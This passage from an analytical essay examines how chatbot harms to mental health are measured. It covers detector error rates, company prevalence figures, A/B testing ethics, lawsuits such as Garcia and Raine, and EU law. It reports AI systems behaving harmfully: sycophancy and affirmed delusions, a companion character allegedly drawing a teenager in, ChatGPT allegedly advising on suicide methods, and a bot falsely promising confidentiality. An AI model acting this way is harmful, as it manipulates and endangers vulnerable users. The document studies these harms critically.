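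The improvement is also smaller on some measures than on others. In the automated test of conversations about psychosis and mania, the share of failing replies fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of about 89%. In real traffic, OpenAI estimated a reduction of 65%. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesirable replies. The use of a different model for comparison may explain part of this gap, and the choice of test cases may also contribute. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. A new model will tend to look better on questions chosen because the old one failed them, so the estimate from real traffic is more relevant to users.

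The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies. OpenAI did not publish kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If clinicians considered half of the replies undesirable, kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54. If they considered only a fifth undesirable, it would be 0.09 to 0.28. Without knowing the share they considered undesirable, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI's standard for a good reply reflects a moderate professional consensus or hardly any.

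### Why most flagged users may be false alarms

Detecting a rare condition is difficult even with an accurate detector. Suppose that 0.15% of users are planning suicide, and that a company's detector has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of them) and a specificity of 99% (it leaves 99% of everyone else unflagged). The accuracy figures are invented, since OpenAI gave none with its estimates. Among a million users, the results would be as follows.

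| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning suicide | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not planning suicide | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users, about 12%, are planning suicide. The detector wrongly flags just 1% of users who are not planning suicide, but there are so many of them that false alarms outnumber correct flags by more than seven to one. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

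The same problem makes it hard to estimate how common a condition is. The detector flags 1.13% of users, over seven times the true share. A company that knows its detector's error rates can correct for this:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, this gives (1.1335 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1), or 0.15%. But if the false-alarm rate is really 1.1%, the same number of flags implies a true share of only 0.04%, and if it is 0.9%, the true share is 0.26%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-alarm rate can thus nearly double the estimate or cut it to about a quarter. A prevalence estimate therefore means little to outsiders unless the company also publishes the detector's error rates and explains how it measured them.

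One solution is to check every flagged user again. If the second check had a specificity of 95% and, like the first, a sensitivity of 90%, and its errors were independent of the first check's, 71% of the users it confirmed would be true cases. It would also miss another 135 people who were planning suicide. Human reviewers could do this for a small app, but hardly for ChatGPT. Among ChatGPT's 800 million users, the detector would flag about 9 million a week. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 19,000 full-time reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

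How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged user. Showing a helpline number to about seven people who don't need it to reach one who does causes almost no harm. Mistakenly alerting parents or the police could do more harm, for example by exposing a teenager's private thoughts to an abusive parent. Setting the threshold too high is also dangerous, because the system can miss people at risk. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reports failures of this kind.

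An imperfect detector is more useful for comparing two versions of a product, because false alarms occur with both versions. An outside trial with perfect measurement would need about 15,600 people in each arm to detect a doubling from 0.15% to 0.30%. With this detector, a company would need about 104,000 in each arm, or roughly one in 8,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI could easily look for rare harms that no university could afford to study. But it would have to check that the detector is equally accurate for both versions, since a model that asks more about users' feelings may lead them to reveal more signs of distress.

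### More recent figures

OpenAI's later posts contain less about how common these problems are. In May 2026, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, and reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. It did not give the starting rate, so this could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. It also gave no new estimate of how many users were in distress. In July, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) stated that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. Many of these teenagers may also use it for comfort, so the figure does not show how many rely on it emotionally. Chakarian reported in October that the company had released its first report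 on teen use.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures of any company. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, so that no researcher had to read them. The study looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her moral judgement or take over decisions that ought to reflect her values. In 0.076% of conversations, Claude showed a severe potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming that a government was plotting against the user. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

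These percentages look similar to OpenAI's, but comparing them would not show which chatbot is safer. Sharma and colleagues reported shares of conversations, while OpenAI reported shares of people. A person who has 20 conversations a week has 20 chances to show a sign of distress, so the share of people affected could be much higher than the share of conversations. Sharma and colleagues also measured what Claude did, whereas OpenAI estimated the state of the user.

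Sharma and colleagues also searched for evidence that harm had occurred, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written for them. They found distorted beliefs of this kind in 0.048% of conversations and think this is probably an underestimate, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. That is reasonable, but false alarms raise the figure, and a false-alarm rate of one in 2,000 conversations would be enough to account for all of it. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts a "moderate" case rated as "severe" as a success.

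The definition of a category can affect a measurement as much as the accuracy of the detector. The medical information service epocrates describes an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations in which the share that concerned mental health depended almost entirely on how the researchers defined that category. The share was 0.21% when they counted only conversations in which a real, identifiable person sought help with a psychological problem.

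Usage data can also improve tests by outsiders. The research organisation Transluce received anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude, and used it to make simulated users more realistic. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of models. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of these conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Three developers also gave Transluce special access to compare their consumer apps with the bare models. The apps showed banners with sources of help, but were otherwise generally no safer. Tests of the bare models are therefore more informative about the large companies' own chatbots, though not about an app like Wren, whose maker has given it its own personality.

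### When the measure of success is use

A company that records whether users come back has a reason to make them come back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the return rate had become an important measure for ChatGPT by April 2025. OpenAI's spokesperson told them that it matters because it shows that the product is useful. It often does, but it doesn't distinguish a pupil who returns because her marks have improved from one who returns because she can no longer write a paragraph alone.

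Users' ratings have a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations Claude users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, judgements or actions received more approval than average. OpenAI had added ratings of this kind to GPT-4o's training. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and some people may want an assistant that decides for them. Still, a user's approval doesn't show that a conversation went well.

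OpenAI also had contrary evidence from its study with MIT, which had linked heavy use to worse outcomes. The safety researchers who worked on the study suggested that ChatGPT should encourage people to take breaks during very long sessions. They were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, according to the version of the New York Times article that the MIT Media Lab posted. OpenAI introduced break reminders only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The criticism was partly fair, because the study did not randomly assign how much people used ChatGPT. But OpenAI could easily have tested reminders on a random half of its heaviest users.

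Safety and growth conflicted again in October 2025. GPT-5 flattered people less and resisted delusions more, and some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by year's end.

A growth target is not proof of wrongdoing, since a chatbot has to be used to help anyone. But OpenAI can count ChatGPT's daily users precisely, while it has only a rough estimate of how many people depend on it too much. A manager who has to choose between the two figures will find the precise one more persuasive, as happened with the GPT-4o update. A company could reduce this bias by setting a limit for harm in advance and giving someone outside the product team the power to stop a release that exceeds it. *Supplementary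 Report* (Virginia Division of Legislative Services, 2026), a legislative commission report, describes an emerging scholarly consensus that design for maximum engagement is a policy concern, and notes the lack of independent, verifiable safety testing.

### Live experiments on users

The A/B tests that could answer these questions are also experiments on people who may not know they are taking part. The best-known dispute about this concerns Facebook, which hid some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 users for one week in January 2012. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The largest effect was about 0.02 standard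 deviations, smaller than the effect of eight weeks of political hints in the trial by Velez and colleagues.

The anger was mostly about consent. The researchers had treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent to the experiment. The journal later published an expression of concern that the study might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out. It also noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules that bind publicly funded researchers.

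The legal scholar Ryan Calo had suggested a remedy a year earlier, in *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013). Companies would set up small committees with varied expertise to judge research on consumers by principles fixed in advance, much as university ethics boards do. Such a board could act quickly and would understand the product. But its members would work for the company, and the GPT-4o update shows that internal doubts can achieve little if the people who hold them cannot block a release.

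The DETOUR Act, which Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced in the US Congress in 2019, would have gone further. It would have required online services with more than 100 million users to get users' informed consent for behavioural or psychological experiments, and approval from an independent review board. At least every 90 days, companies would also have had to tell users and the public about experiments meant to increase engagement. Congress did not pass the bill, and its sponsors have since reintroduced it. The threshold would include ChatGPT but exempt the firm behind Wren, even if that firm tested which farewell message kept lonely teenagers online longest.

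Defenders of A/B tests argue that a company also experiments on its users when it changes a product without testing it, but does so on everyone at once and learns nothing. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer calls the tendency to overlook this the "A/B illusion". Meyer and colleagues ran a series of surveys for *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019) and found that people often disapproved of a randomised comparison of two policies even when they had no objection to giving everyone either one.

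The GPT-4o update supports this reply. OpenAI's A/B test exposed a small number of users to the sycophantic version before the release exposed hundreds of millions. If OpenAI had measured sycophancy during the test, the experiment would have protected far more people than it put at risk. Banning such tests, or making them so slow that companies release updates without them, could leave users worse off.

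The reply is less convincing if a company has reason to think that one version is worse for users, or if it runs the test to find out which version is harder to stop using, because it is then not comparing two acceptable options. It would therefore make sense to base the level of review on what the change might do to people. A test of two shades of blue doesn't need a committee's approval. A change to how warmly an AI companion talks to teenagers should have an independent review, a measure of users' welfare as well as their use, and a rule for stopping early if users come to harm.

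Full consent to every test is less practical, because people who know exactly what a company is testing may behave differently. Users could instead agree in general terms and learn the details afterwards, as the DETOUR Act's reports would have allowed. The opt-in testing that OpenAI proposed after the sycophancy episode respects consent better, but the enthusiasts who volunteer may not be the people a new version would harm.

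### Access that companies can withdraw

Outsiders could check a company's figures if they had its data, and social media companies used to offer some access voluntarily. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team in 2017, describes how they withdrew it. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. In 2023 Twitter ended academics' free access to its data and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to monitor Facebook and Instagram. The companies could do this because no law required them to provide access, although the EU has since given researchers a legal right to some platform data.

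Belli sees chatbot companies in a similar position today. They choose the tests, define what counts as harmful behaviour and publish the results without needing anyone else to confirm them. Belli considers this worse than European food law, which defines "safe" and has national authorities take samples. Outside researchers can ask users to donate their conversations, but this is slow, and people who agree may have less to hide. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, argues that lawsuits are no substitute for company data.

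Privacy is a serious reason for caution about giving researchers access to chatbot conversations. Belli notes that social media companies had to infer people's weaknesses from their clicks, whereas people tell chatbots about their weaknesses directly. A rule that let any researcher read these conversations could do more harm than the products under study.

*Enabling independent research* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit evaluator METR design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. Claude read the conversations and answered the researchers' questions about them, and the teams received only totals and descriptions of groups. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then tried for up to two weeks to identify users from the results, and failed. The teams could publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic,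 which could review their work only for privacy, confidential information, research accuracy and material that might help people misuse Claude.

This arrangement protects users well but measures harm poorly. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the tool tends to interpret conversations too negatively and may, for example, describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic had checked the tool's accuracy at identifying the topic of a conversation, but not at judging a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state, and it advises against using the descriptions to estimate how common a harm is. The company removed one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading results, but nobody could check this by reading the conversations.

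The pilot was also slow and expensive, and Anthropic chose partners it already knew. It hopes to expand the programme. It has published the totals that the three teams received, so these will remain available whatever it decides. As with the social media companies' programmes, researchers can get new data only while Anthropic is willing to provide it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outside assessors work inside the companies, also by agreement.

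## Evidence from deaths, lawsuits and incident reports

A court can order a company to hand over records that the company would not give a researcher. But courts usually act only after someone has been harmed, and they examine one person's case at a time.

Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old from Florida, began using the companion app Character.AI in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became dependent on characters based on *Game of Thrones*, spent more time alone in his bedroom and quit his basketball team. A therapist, unaware of the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In February 2024 Sewell killed himself, moments after a character asked him to come home to her. This account comes from the summary of Garcia's lawsuit in *Order* (2025), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, and has not been tested at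 trial.

### What a single case can establish

If the messages are genuine, a case like this shows that a companion app can talk to a child at risk in this way, because one did, however well it might have done in tests. A full transcript also records the order of events over months, including who first raised a subject and how the product responded, which short simulated conversations cannot do.

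The public rarely sees the full transcript. The Florida order reproduces the messages that Garcia's lawyers chose to highlight. In another case, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the father of Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old from Lebanon, said the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Anyone with the logs could check that count, but it is much harder to determine whether the conversations contributed to the boy's death.

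A case also cannot show how often such harm occurs, because it includes no information about unharmed users. In the petition behind the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), lawyers suing OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users in the United States at 67.7 million in August 2025. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. At that rate, roughly 9,500 of these users would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and some of them would have talked to it beforehand. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the rate by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 95 deaths a year. A few dozen lawsuits are compatible with either effect, and prevented deaths do not lead to lawsuits.

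The hardest question is what would have happened without the product. Doctors who suspect that a drug caused a reaction ask whether the symptoms fade when the patient stops taking it and return when the patient starts again. The same check can strengthen a report of a delusion that developed during chatbot use, but it is impossible if the user has died.

In a civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that the product more likely than not contributed to the harm. Experiments can provide a starting point. If a product multiplies the risk of a crisis by *R*, then (*R* − 1) ÷ *R* of its users' crises would not have happened without it. This assumes the product doesn't prevent any crises or bring forward ones that would have happened later. The table applies the formula to a product with 100 million users, of whom 150,000 would have a crisis without it.

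| Risk multiplied by | Extra crises | Chance that the product caused a given user's crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 15,000 | 9% |
| 1.2 | 30,000 | 17% |
| 2 | 150,000 | 50% |
| 5 | 600,000 | 80% |

A product that raised the risk by a fifth would cause 30,000 crises, but every victim would lose in court if these statistics were the only evidence. Evidence about the individual can change the odds. The product is more likely to have caused the crisis if the user had no earlier symptoms and the chatbot introduced the idea he acted on, and less likely if he had been ill for years. Courts therefore need both experimental trials and chat transcripts, but there are currently few trials of rare harms.

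### Garcia and the companies behind the app

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Character Technologies built both the model and the app. The founders had worked at Google on an earlier model, LaMDA. Garcia alleges that Google refused to release LaMDA, citing its safety and fairness policies, but later contributed technology to Character.AI and supplied the computing it ran on. Google replied that it neither made nor distributed the app.

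In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including those against Google. At this stage a judge has to treat the plaintiff's allegations as true, so she decided only which claims the law might support if the allegations were true.

Under the Florida law Conway applied, the maker of a component is liable if the component is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker takes a substantial part in building it into the finished product and this makes the product defective. Google would not have been liable just because the app used technology similar to what Google had already made public. Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided the app's maker, Character Technologies, partly because Google had allegedly tailored its cloud services to the company rather than offering the same services to everyone.

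By this reasoning, the developer behind Wren would face a greater risk of liability if it had helped the firm adapt the model for lonely teenagers than if it had only sold ordinary API access. A defect in the model itself could make the developer liable either way. The rule is understandable, but it gives developers a reason to avoid working closely with small customers, who may need the most help with testing.

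### Product, service or speech

Strict product liability applies only to products, and the defendants argued that Character.AI is a service. Courts also generally do not treat ideas or words as products, so nobody can sue the publisher of a novel over a defective plot. Conway answered that the app is a product so far as the claims concern its design. She gave examples from Garcia's complaint: the app did not confirm users' ages, offered no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms.

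This distinction comes from litigation about social media. Chambers' legal guide *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes Garcia as extending to chatbots the reasoning courts had applied to features such as endless scrolling and push notifications. Bloomberg Law's *Social media giants must stand trial* (2025) reported that a Los Angeles judge ruled in November 2025 that juries should decide whether Meta, ByteDance, Alphabet and Snap had designed their platforms to addict young people. The first trial was due to start in January 2026.

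Design is harder to separate from content in a chatbot than on social media. A court can consider endless scrolling separately from the posts, which other people wrote. Training a companion chatbot to be clingy is also a design decision, but it reaches the user only as words. Behavioural tests could help, because pleading that recurs across hundreds of simulated users is much more plausibly a feature of the design than a single pleading message, which might be due to chance.

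The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all of Garcia's claims, because users have a right to receive what the characters write. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but at that stage she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech. The defendants had compared their characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has held are protected. Conway wanted them to explain why words strung together by a language model express ideas in the same way.

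FIRE, a free-speech group, calls the judge's analysis cursory in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The criticism has some merit, since many adults use these apps to write fiction and a company afraid of lawsuits might restrict them too heavily. But even if the output is speech, a claim about missing age checks concerns the app's design rather than its output.

In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle Garcia's case, along with suits by other families in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). The settlement means no higher court will rule on these questions in Garcia's case. The court documents did not disclose the terms.

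### Raine and the argument over causes

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who killed himself that April, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports their allegation that ChatGPT advised their son on methods of suicide and offered to help him write a note. They also allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI built both the model and the product, so the dispute about suppliers that complicated Garcia's case does not arise here.

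In November 2025, OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had not caused the death. Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case* reports OpenAI's arguments that ChatGPT had issued more than 100 crisis prompts, that Adam had misused the product, and that he had other risk factors. OpenAI also invoked Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. This defence fits a chatbot less well than a social network, because the model itself produces the disputed replies.

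The crisis prompts can support either side. They suggest that ChatGPT repeatedly recognised signs of danger and pointed Adam towards help, but also that the conversations continued anyway. A count of prompts measures the product's conduct, and a jury would also need to know what happened after each one.

A user's responsibility depends partly on what the company could foresee. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of suicidal planning or intent, so it can hardly call such conversations unexpected today. The estimate does not prove what OpenAI knew in early 2025, when its investigators were not yet searching for signs of self-harm. Not searching may count against OpenAI if a jury decides that a careful company would have done so.

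Juries in the social-media cases face a similar problem. Companies and teenagers have argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Such evidence can reveal another cause of a teenager's distress, but it can also mislead, because violence at home may make a child more vulnerable to a manipulative product, and both can contribute to the same breakdown.

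### Later suits

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated Raine with eleven other suits against OpenAI, over the objection of Adam's father. The petition for coordination blamed a combination of persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, pressure to continue a conversation and constant availability. By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected at least 50, with litigation possibly lasting years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

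Some of the newer plaintiffs represent people who were harmed by someone else's conversations with a chatbot. Fortune (2025) reported that the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. They allege that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions and directed them at her before he killed her and himself. Any consent her son gave as a user could not cover the risk to her.

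In other cases the causal question is narrower. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to reduce the medication keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A neurologist could read that schedule and judge whether it was dangerous more directly than any expert could judge whether months of flattery made someone delusional.

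A state that sues a company over a misleading safety claim can concentrate on what the company knew when it made the claim, instead of proving what caused one person's death. On 14 October 2026 eight attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, announced separate suits against OpenAI, and Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. Bernard and Hendrix see many parallels with the states' claims against Meta, which ended in a settlement in August. Internal tests become central evidence in suits of this kind, and the risk is that companies will respond by publishing less about safety.

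Schools may find it harder to recover their costs. A California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against social media companies, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. If courts treat chatbot companies the same way, a school that hires a counsellor for pupils who depend on Wren may have to cover the expense itself.

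### How internal tests come to light

During discovery, each side in a lawsuit has to give the other relevant documents, which can include test results, warnings from staff and the reasons for releasing a product. Discovery can be quick. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported that a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI until eight days after the woman sued to hand the man's chat logs to her lawyers. In the coordinated ChatGPT cases, however, the February order barred new discovery motions until a judge had been assigned to manage those cases.

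Internal records matter most when the dispute is about what a company knew. According to Michigan Public (2026), families sued OpenAI after a February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, because the company had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but had not reported the attacker. Further suits allege that public-relations executives overrode the safety team's recommendation to refer the account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The emails and meeting notes from that decision could show who is right.

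In a Florida case about a different shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is much harder to make when the company has already flagged the attacker's account.

Companies can make their legal position worse by investigating whether their products cause harm. Judge Conway let the claim that Google had aided Character Technologies proceed partly because Google's own staff had allegedly studied the dangers of its models, which made it plausible that Google knew the app was defective. It would be harder to accuse a company of knowing about dangers it had never studied. Negligence law partly offsets this, and a legal duty to test would go further, because failing to test would itself be a breach.

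Much of what discovery uncovers never reaches the public. OpenAI filed the full transcripts in the Raine case under seal, so outsiders have to rely on the passages each side quotes. Garcia's lawyers expected discovery to show that Character Technologies had misrepresented the safety of its product, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. Because the case settled, no trial will examine whether they were right.

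Courts have good reason to keep a dead teenager's conversations private, and a grieving family may prefer a settlement now to a public trial in three years. These reasons apply much less to a company's test results. A judge could seal the conversations but release the tests with names and trade secrets removed, and a settlement could require the company to give its test records to a regulator.

### The sale of Character.AI

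Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Two days later a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

Character.AI was offering its models, training data and users' private conversations for sale or license (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). The conversations came from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. According to California's attorney general, the data linked each chat to a user's profile and included risk scores for users the company had flagged (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Character.AI Chat Sale*). The company's privacy policy had promised not to sell personal information. The only bidder the company had disclosed by late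 November was set up a day before it was selected, according to Constantin (2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

Forty-one states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of the data. In early December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that a buyer had bid over $32 million for the platform, subject to the court's approval. It said the service would continue and user data would move with it, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

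A bankruptcy filing pauses most private lawsuits against a company, and people with unpaid claims share whatever remains after secured lenders take their part. A buyer in bankruptcy usually acquires the business free of old claims, so the app can continue under an owner who is not liable for past harm. Injured users are left to compete for a share of a sum close to the assets of the invented firm behind Wren. The risk that a defendant will be insolvent gave Garcia's lawyers good reason to sue Google too.

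Keeping children's conversations out of the sale protects their privacy, but if the company then deletes the conversations, it may destroy the best evidence of what its characters said to children. The risk scores are especially valuable because they could show which users the company thought were in danger and whether it did anything to help them. A court could resolve the conflict by having an independent custodian keep a sealed copy for pending cases and delete it on a fixed date. Jones would also pause the sale of the models until the court knows whether the company had a legal right to the data used to train them.

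### AI toys

Campaign groups can produce evidence before anyone sues. When the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America tested Character.AI, a chatbot posing as a therapist told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Jones reports that the attorneys general quoted this promise to the bankruptcy court.

US PIRG's tests of AI toys had a faster effect. In November 2025 the group reported that Kumma, a teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had discussed sexual topics with testers and told them where to find knives and matches. OpenAI suspended the bear's maker, FoloToy, for breaking its rules. FoloToy withdrew the toy and put it back on sale later that month, after what it called a safety review.

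A model developer can thus stop a dangerous product in a day, whereas a lawsuit takes years. But as a supplier enforcing a contract, OpenAI had no duty to publish its findings or explain when a toy maker might regain access, and parents could not check its review. A product that no outsider had tested might have stayed on sale.

In November 2026, a group of British MPs and peers argued in a letter that no UK regulator checks AI toys for psychological harm. A toy inspector can test whether a toy bear's eye comes off in a child's mouth, but a developmental psychologist would need several months of observation to find out whether a four-year-old comes to prefer the bear to other children.

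### Incident databases

Incident databases collect reports of harm from many sources, largely the press. They help testers discover kinds of failure nobody had thought to look for, and testers can turn well-documented incidents into scenarios for simulated users.

Incident reports are much less useful for comparing products. Suppose two companion apps each seriously harm 100 users a year. The first is famous and keeps a full chat history, so 20 families find the conversations and half of them contact a journalist. The second is obscure and deletes its messages, so only two families find anything and one contacts a journalist. A database would contain ten incidents for the first app and one for the second, although they did equal harm. Publicity also affects trends. After a well-known lawsuit, more parents will check their children's phones, and the number of reports can rise even while the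 products are improving.

Incident databases will also miss patients whose clinicians record their symptoms without asking about chatbots, as Sewell's therapist illustrates.

Counting each lawsuit as a separate incident creates the opposite error, because it exaggerates the number of events. The shooting in Tumbler Ridge led to seven suits in April 2026 and more in September. The deaths of Suzanne Adams and her son led to a state case about her killing and a federal case about his suicide, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains.

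People who repeat an allegation can also end up stating it as fact. Jones cites an entry in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public collection of AI risks and incidents, for the claim that Character.AI's chatbots engaged in grooming and predatory behaviour towards users posing as minors. The entry's web address includes the word "allegedly", which Jones leaves out. A database can reduce this problem by labelling each claim as an allegation, a company's admission, a replicated test or a court's finding, and by updating the label when a case ends.

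## What laws and bills require, and of whom

Unlike a lawsuit, which is brought against one company after someone has been hurt, a statute can bind a whole industry in advance. It can also specify who must run a test, what expertise the testers need and who sees the results. The laws now in force for chatbots usually specify which company is responsible, but few require testing of how the product affects people, and hardly any specify who is qualified to judge such a test.

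### Europe's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. To prove that Wren breaks the ban, an authority would have to show four things:

1. Wren uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique, such as pretending to be hurt when a user logs off.
2. The technique appreciably impairs users' ability to make an informed decision.
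3. Users therefore do something they would not otherwise have done, such as talking to Wren until three in the morning.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Simulated conversations could settle whether a product uses a technique described in the ban. Establishing what users would otherwise have done requires a comparison, ideally an A/B test in which half of the users get a version that does not try to stop them from leaving. Only the firm can easily run that test, and the ban does not require it to.

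The Act also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. This ban fits Wren better, because the authority would not have to prove that the technique was manipulative, though it would still have to prove distorted behaviour and significant harm.

*The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, a critique on the OECD's AI policy site, objected that an earlier draft of the Act covered only subliminal techniques, which have little proven effect, and ignored ordinary design choices that steer people. Legislators added manipulative and deceptive techniques but did not adopt the critique's proposal to list harm to a person's time and autonomy. An AI companion that takes up a teenager's evenings but does no other harm may therefore be lawful.

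The maximum fine is the higher of €35 million and 7% of worldwide annual turnover, or the lower of the two for small companies. If the firm behind Wren were a small company with a turnover of 20 million, it would owe at most 1.4 million. In the earlier example, a test cut the probability of harm from 10% to 2%, so it would reduce the firm's expected fine by at most 8% of 1.4 million, or about 0.1 million. With the 2.4 million saved in damages, the total saving is half the cost of the test. The authority's power to take Wren off the market is a much bigger threat to the firm than the fine.

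### Duties for the largest companies

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. It lists four risks that every signatory must assess: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Experiments on political persuasion, like those of Hackenburg and colleagues, are clearly relevant. An AI's clingy personality might also count if it reaches a million teenagers, but a developer could reasonably read the definition as covering only propaganda.

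The code is unusually specific about expertise. Evaluation teams must have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk being evaluated, and the code gives a doctorate or three years of relevant work as examples of suitable qualifications. Developers must usually also bring in outside evaluators. Developers send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, but publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

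The Digital Services Act covers emotional harm more directly. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year whether their services have serious negative effects on minors or on people's physical and mental well-being, and must pay for an independent audit. But legislators wrote the Act for services that spread or find other people's content, and a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit that description well. Wren would also have too few users for these requirements to apply.

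These thresholds make sense for propaganda, which matters mostly at scale, but less so for dependence, because a small app can harm each of its users as badly as a large one.

### A new liability law for software

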